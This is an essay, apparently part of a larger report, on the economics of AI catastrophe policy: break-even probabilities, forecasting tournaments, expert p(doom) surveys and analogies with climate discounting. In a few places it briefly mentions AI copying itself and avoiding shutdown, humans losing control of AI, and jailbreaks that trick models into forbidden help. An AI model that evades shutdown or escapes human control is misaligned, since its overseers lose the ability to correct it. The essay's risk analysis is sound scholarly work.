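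Even arguments from rights or precaution usually depend on probabilities, because few people would hold them at every level of risk. Häggström wants the consent of most of humanity before anyone launches a superintelligence. Others think a speculative danger doesn't entitle a government to restrict what developers publish. Someone who demands worldwide consent for a 1% risk of extinction would probably not demand it for a risk of one in a trillion, and a defender of open publication would presumably give way if disaster were almost certain. The level of risk at which they would change their minds shows how strongly they hold the principle, but it doesn't reveal how likely they think the danger is.

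### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable estimates

A more basic objection is that nobody has a probability reliable enough to compare with a break-even point. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that none of the methods for estimating existential risk from AI provides a justification.

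Most estimates of risk come from past cases. For car insurance, using a different set of accident records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers, for example, can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable theory exists for either.

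That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less.

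Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to trust, because ordinary forecasts hardly test how well someone handles very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under common scoring rules, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score higher.

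That calculation overstates the problem because it assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. A rough recalculation suggests that if they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about events comparable to human extinction.

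Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and forecasting attracts people who worry about existential risk. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high. Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share.

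#### A comparison instead of an estimate

In this situation, the official can use break-even analysis, which requires judging only whether a catastrophe is more likely than the break-even figure, not how likely it is. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends the method to regulators with serious gaps in their knowledge, while acknowledging that it falls short of a full analysis.

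At the median estimates of both groups in the tournament, spending $1 billion on AI safety at least breaks even if it removes more than about 1 in 13,000 of the danger. If it removes less than about 1 in 100,000, it doesn't break even at either median. The eightfold gap between the medians affects whether the spending breaks even only if the share of danger removed lies between those two values.

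The reply is much weaker for a one-year halt. The 0.76% threshold, which counts only living people, lies between the two groups' medians, so a government would have to decide which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most burdensome policies, which worry them most.

Their own recommendations also have break-even points. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which puts the break-even points of those policies near zero. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader of the essay pointed out, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and this claim needs as much support as the forecasts do.

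Another reader asked what the baseline probability means for AI. For climate change, one can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no clear case of "no safety work", because companies work on making their systems controllable simply to have a product that sells. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's p(doom) as an input. A policy's break-even point doesn't require p(doom), because it depends on the difference between the world with the policy and the world without it. That difference is well defined, though no easier to estimate.

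### Farber's doubts about the comparison

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defended break-even analysis in a 2014 lecture. He thinks it works best when an agency can put an upper or lower limit on a benefit it can't estimate. Farber replied that an agency that knows too little to estimate a risk may also be unable to set reliable limits. Officials failed to anticipate attacks with passenger jets, the blowout of a deep-water oil rig and a nuclear meltdown after a tsunami. Each year without an accident makes such dangers easier to dismiss, and colleagues who think alike reinforce the mistake.

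Farber's best point is about unlikely but very high values of a risk. Suppose a rule breaks even at a yearly risk of 1%, and an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average risk, weighted by those chances, is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 20% case. The rule's expected benefit is therefore about twice its cost. The official should compare this average with the 1% threshold, but may instead reject the rule because the true risk is probably below it.

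He also warns that break-even analysis encourages officials to accept or reject a single proposal. The Justice Department's standards against prison rape passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stronger ones, and the department refused. For AI, a stricter version of the testing rule might cost $6 billion instead of $2 billion and remove 40% instead of 20% of the danger of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The basic rule breaks even at 1% a year and the extra $4 billion for the stricter one at 2%, so a supporter who thinks the risk is 5% should want the stricter rule.

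We can also infer much more from someone's support for an option when we know which others they turned down. If someone accepts these figures and prefers the basic rule both to nothing and to the stricter version, their estimate lies between 1% and 2%.

Farber also worries about how to value the loss. Sunstein suggested using the value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, as a benchmark for other benefits. Protecting a sea otter, for example, should be worth less than that. Farber objects that the figure measures how much extra pay workers want for slightly riskier jobs, which has little to do with the value of a species or of equal access for disabled people. It has even less to do with the value of keeping human control over AI, so a break-even point for a loss of control without mass deaths depends on a comparison nobody knows how to make.

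Farber concludes that the case for break-even analysis is unproven, not that agencies should abandon it.

### Catastrophes that compete for money

The formula also treats AI as the only danger. Martin and Pindyck show why this is a mistake when policies are very expensive. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the share of consumption that people would give up forever to eliminate it. Each payment leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more, and the payments can't total more than 100% of consumption.

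In their model, with a risk aversion of 2, suppose society faces five equally serious dangers. Removing any one alone would be worth 14% of consumption and would cost 10%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But the best policy is to remove three and leave the other two in place.

The best choice can be more surprising when the dangers differ. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the benefit of averting one catastrophe far exceeds the cost, while for each of two others it only narrowly exceeds the cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to avert only the other two.

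Other dangers can also strengthen the case for acting on AI. Sufficiently risk-averse people will pay more to avert one catastrophe when others threaten them, because they expect to be poorer and so value what they have left more highly. If they are pessimistic about pandemics and nuclear war, they therefore have reason to spend more on AI safety, unless they have already spent the money on preventing those other catastrophes.

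This matters for a long halt or for programs on the scale of Jones's 5% of GDP, but not much for a $2 billion testing rule, which is tiny compared with the economy. Someone may accept every figure about AI and still oppose a halt or a program that large because they want to deal with another danger first.

### Losses with no upper limit

The break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *L*), gets smaller as the loss grows, and if the loss has no limit it falls to zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that something like this could happen with climate change. His "dismal theorem" supposes that we have to learn from limited data how widely the possible outcomes are spread. This uncertainty makes the distribution "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme losses become less likely only slowly as they get larger. The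 harm they do to well-being grows faster than their probability shrinks, so society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little extra consumption in the future.

A probability threshold of zero is useless for choosing a policy, because it would justify both halting AI to prevent an unlimited loss and racing to build AI if AI had any chance of preventing a different unlimited loss.

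Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value people place on the survival of civilization. The minimum is about 1% of today's level if that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. But he warns that any such limit only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the limit. AI policy has the same problem, because the break-even probability for a halt depends heavily on how many future people we count.

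William Nordhaus, another climate economist, disputed how often the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2010) argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that it applies only if the tail is very fat and people regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. People who held that view would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit. Real societies tolerate very small risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

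Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found the tail was too thin to produce an infinite result unless people's risk aversion was about 4 or more, higher than economists usually find. This is weak evidence about AI, since the data consist of wars, revolutions and commodity shocks that every country survived. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that deserve attention.

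His other objection, which applies more directly to AI, is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not include any policies. Even someone who thinks the possible loss is unlimited has to show that a particular rule would make it less likely. This objection resembles Parson's complaint that Posner left out effectiveness.

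## Whether stating the numbers has clarified disputes

Researchers can ask people for their probabilities directly, since policies reveal so little about what people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done this since 2022 with experts and with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Its studies test whether people who disagree come closer to agreement after exchanging probabilities, and whether those probabilities prove accurate.

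### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the medians for AI extinction given earlier (3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters). From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They explained their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

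The format may be partly to blame. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting nearly everything by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants as eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts.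 Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The five-point drop wasn't all due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

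Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. FRI therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could reduce the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

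No crux could have done much better on average, because anyone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now. In one of FRI's illustrations, a concerned person at 25% sees a 20% chance of news that would lower their estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of news that would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%. A skeptic at 1% might likewise have a 20% chance of rising to 3.4% and an 80% chance of falling to 0.4%. Most of the gap between them would disappear if each got the news they consider less likely.

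The project did better at locating the disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this around 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, as Cotra suspected. Someone who expects four more centuries of human control can take the long-run danger seriously and still see little reason to slow AI down today.

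### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
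| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results give little help in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The participants' errors about mathematics tests are a reason to expect faster progress, but only weak evidence about whether advanced AI would kill people.

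Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast of the top score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR had already measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

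Such surprises seem to be bringing the groups' views closer together. When panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025, experts averaged 7.86 and superforecasters 7.50. Nine months later, the same people averaged 8.06 and 7.89, so the gap had halved. FRI didn't ask them to debate each other in between, which suggests that watching AI improve persuaded the skeptics more than arguments had.

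### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

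| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference in risk between the rows is 8 percentage points by 2100. If slowing AI down removed that difference, and each catastrophe killed only 10% of people, it would save 0.8% of humanity on average. That is about the same as the largest share of people who could die because of a one-year halt.

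However, AI might advance slowly because it is hard to build, and a world where that is true may be safer for other reasons. A government that forced progress to slow might therefore gain much less than the 8 points, particularly if a rival kept going. To estimate the effect of a rule, forecasters would have to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the government adopts it.

### What AI researchers estimate

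The standard survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison when it put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' 10% is hardly an independent estimate, since they learned from text written by people.

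The result depends on who answers and how the question is worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the doomers' perspective. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event began, their average answer was 50.5%.

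Another survey's numbers are hard to believe as they stand. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The 24 categories overlap and include gradual harms such as unemployment, which may explain part of the difference. Experts who assess one danger at a time may also forget how quickly small probabilities add up.

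Several researchers at leading companies gave much higher estimates in 2026 than the survey's median:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
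- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% for extinction, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures come from Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

Only Williams explicitly gives a baseline probability, which is the probability if nobody adopts the policies in dispute. The other figures may already allow for some government action.

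#### Comparing the estimates with the break-even points

For illustration, the next table takes each estimate as the baseline probability of extinction and shows how much of that danger each policy would have to remove to break even. As before, the spending column counts only American lives. The other two columns count everyone alive today and assume that superintelligence would have prevented all deaths.

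| Estimate | $1 billion for safety research | One-year halt | 60–90-day wait after each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 13,000 | Can't break even | 58–84% |
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | 1 in 170,000 | 14% | 4–6% |
| 10% (Hubinger and Nanda's minimum) | 1 in 340,000 | 7% | 2–3% |
| 50% (Irving) | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.8% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 70% (Williams) | 1 in 2.4 million | 0.3% | 0.1% |

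Irving could support a halt even if he thought it would reduce the danger very little, while the median researcher would need to believe that a one-year halt removes a seventh of the danger. That belief isn't absurd, since a year removes almost half in the AI Futures Project's example. Researchers could therefore favor a halt without agreeing with Irving. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which isn't surprising given these figures.

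A warning without a number is harder to use. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI alignment research, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. If "meaningful" means 5%, the 60–90-day wait has to remove about 5% of the danger to break even. If it means 50%, the wait has to remove about a twentieth as much. (Christiano is also talking about losing control, which people might survive.)

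#### A survey that asked for thresholds

Hardly anyone asks people both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology asked both questions in a survey of 111 American national security professionals between April and July, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Forty percent gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million people by 2050. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes that level as the highest risk at which the respondent would keep pushing for American leadership in AI.

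Asking both questions of the same person is an improvement, because nobody has to guess what level of danger a respondent would tolerate. But the result doesn't show that 61% want the United States to stop, because comparing the risk with a limit ignores how much stopping would reduce the risk. If China would build the same systems, stopping might remove little of the danger or even add to it, so someone who puts the risk above their limit could still want the United States to continue.

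### Forecasts with and without a policy

None of the estimates in the table includes how much a policy would reduce the risk, a number the other columns require. Forecasters can supply it by estimating the probability of harm if the government adopts the policy and if it doesn't, then taking the difference.

Two forecasts would also distinguish Ana and Ben, the imaginary people who support the testing rule for different reasons. Ana would say that the rule lowers the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, and Ben would say from 10% to 9.5%.

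In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median estimates.

| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
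| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their most capable models' parameters private and protect the models against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Governments also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

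The safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, which removes about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, so the safeguards break even at a cost of 0.85% of that, or $8.5 billion a year. The last column below counts only Americans and assumes that they die in proportion to their share of the world's population.

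| Deaths in the epidemic | Break-even cost per year, all deaths | Break-even cost per year, American deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $8.5 billion | $350 million |
| 1 million | $85 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10 million | $850 billion | $35 billion |

The first row is a minimum, because FRI asked about epidemics with *more* than 100,000 deaths. Screening DNA orders is probably cheap by comparison. Losing open models may be the larger drawback, and the forecasts can't show whether that loss is worthwhile because FRI asked about the two safeguards together. If screening accounts for nearly all of the reduction in risk, governments could leave open models unrestricted.

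The $8.5 billion figure also depends on AI giving half of non-experts this ability. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and the safeguards do nothing otherwise, the figure falls to $850 million.

#### Checking the forecasts against an experiment

A laboratory trial suggests that the danger of AI helping novices build a virus is further off than many people thought. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before the results were known. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

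After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, participants lowered their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of how the risk would change with future trial results also fell into a noticeably narrower range. This is the clearest convergence in FRI's work, but participants received the results and the forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

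The trial also gives a reason to distrust conditional forecasts. In the first study, the median expert said the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked about nearly the same kind of outbreak, the median answer was still 0.3%. The participants weren't all the same people, and some may not have known about o3. Even so, people seem to overestimate how alarmed they will be when a warning sign appears, which matters to anyone who plans to wait for one before regulating.

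### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the risk

One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. The skeptic is right about cheap policies. For example, spending $1 billion on safety is easy to justify at either probability if it removes one ten-thousandth of the danger. But the skeptic is wrong about a one-year halt if only people alive today count. At 25%, the halt breaks even if it removes about 4% of the danger. At 1%, the halt can't break even, because the expected loss is 0.6% of humanity, less than the 0.76% that could be lost through the delay.

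Public agreements between opponents follow the same pattern. In October 2024, Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed it, wrote a joint article in *Time*. They agreed that AI companies should disclose important new capabilities, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, publish their arguments that the models are safe, and protect whistleblowers.

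A year later, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity. Both sides supported transparency, audits and more government expertise. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

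Neither agreement required a shared probability. With the earlier illustrative inputs, registering a model breaks even at a 1 in 400,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm, and few people who have thought about AI are confident that the chance is lower than that. People still disagree about stricter policies. Kokotajlo wants a pause of several years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make the world less safe. They disagree about whether restrictions reduce or increase risk, so agreeing on p(doom) would not settle the dispute.

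The open letter on pacing may have attracted so many signatures for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI deliberately. Because the letter's only request is for these tools, people who doubt the world will need a slowdown can sign it alongside people who want one immediately.

### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

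Climate economists traced most of a comparable dispute to one input, the discount rate. In 2006, the British economist Nicholas Stern reported to his government that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world GDP every year, forever, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Nordhaus, whose own model recommended a slower start, replied in 2007 that Stern's conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate.

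Economists often calculate the rate as

*r* = δ + η × *g*

where δ is how much less people's well-being counts merely because they live later, η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives 1.4% a year. Nordhaus used 1.5%, 2 and about 2%, which gives 5.5%. A $1 trillion loss a century from now counts as about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's near-zero δ into his own model and left the rest unchanged, the best carbon tax rose about tenfold.

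Stating their discount rates made the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus much clearer. The two could largely agree about physics and still want very different carbon taxes, because Stern thought it wrong to discount people for being born later and Nordhaus thought the rate should match what investors actually earn. Identifying this disagreement did not lead either of them to adopt the other's rate. Weitzman suggested that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons, since the risk of extreme warming could justify strong action even at a higher rate.

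Over the next decade, though, the profession moved closer to agreement. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2018) surveyed about 200 experts and found a median long-run discount rate of 2%, which more than three quarters of them considered acceptable. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a central rate of 2% when it estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $190, up from the government's earlier figure of $51. It had also updated its climate models. The next government nevertheless went back to the 2003 version of *Circular A-4* and its 7% default.

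For AI, the closest equivalent to Stern's δ is the weight a person gives to future generations, which can change the break-even point for a halt by a factor of more than a million. But the AI dispute has at least two other equally uncertain inputs, the baseline probability and the effectiveness of policies. Nordhaus could reproduce most of Stern's result by changing one number, but nobody has shown that a single change would turn a typical AI skeptic into a supporter of a halt.

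### False precision and hardened positions

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that numbers make guesses look like knowledge, and FRI's own work provides some evidence for this. In a public survey that FRI ran alongside the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. Comparing such an unstable answer with a break-even point isn't useful. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected because they were used to probabilities or had already thought about the question. This is plausible, but FRI had not tested the effect on those participants.

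Numbers can also be wrong in ways that words would not be. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported that LEAP's experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, might have answered 25%. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers noticed the error and FRI corrected it. A vague claim that experts consider rapid progress "quite possible" would have been harder to catch. Similarly, the Brookings article's claim that AI had hit a wall could be contradicted by later events only because it was definite enough to check.

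There is less evidence that numbers harden positions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that online debate has begun to turn tribal, with names like "doomer" and "accelerationist". People may come to treat a high or low p(doom) as a sign of which group they belong to. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the two groups' medians moved slightly closer together. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared, but group loyalty could also explain it.

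None of these projects had a comparison group that debated AI risk without numbers, so they can't show whether numbers helped or hurt. The best experimental evidence comes from another field. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals assessments of risky actions, either in words or as numerical probabilities. Those who received numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering more information, the opposite of what critics of precision had feared. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate participants. If the same is true of AI, an official probably benefits from seeing other people's probabilities, while an advocate who announces their own may become too confident in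 it.
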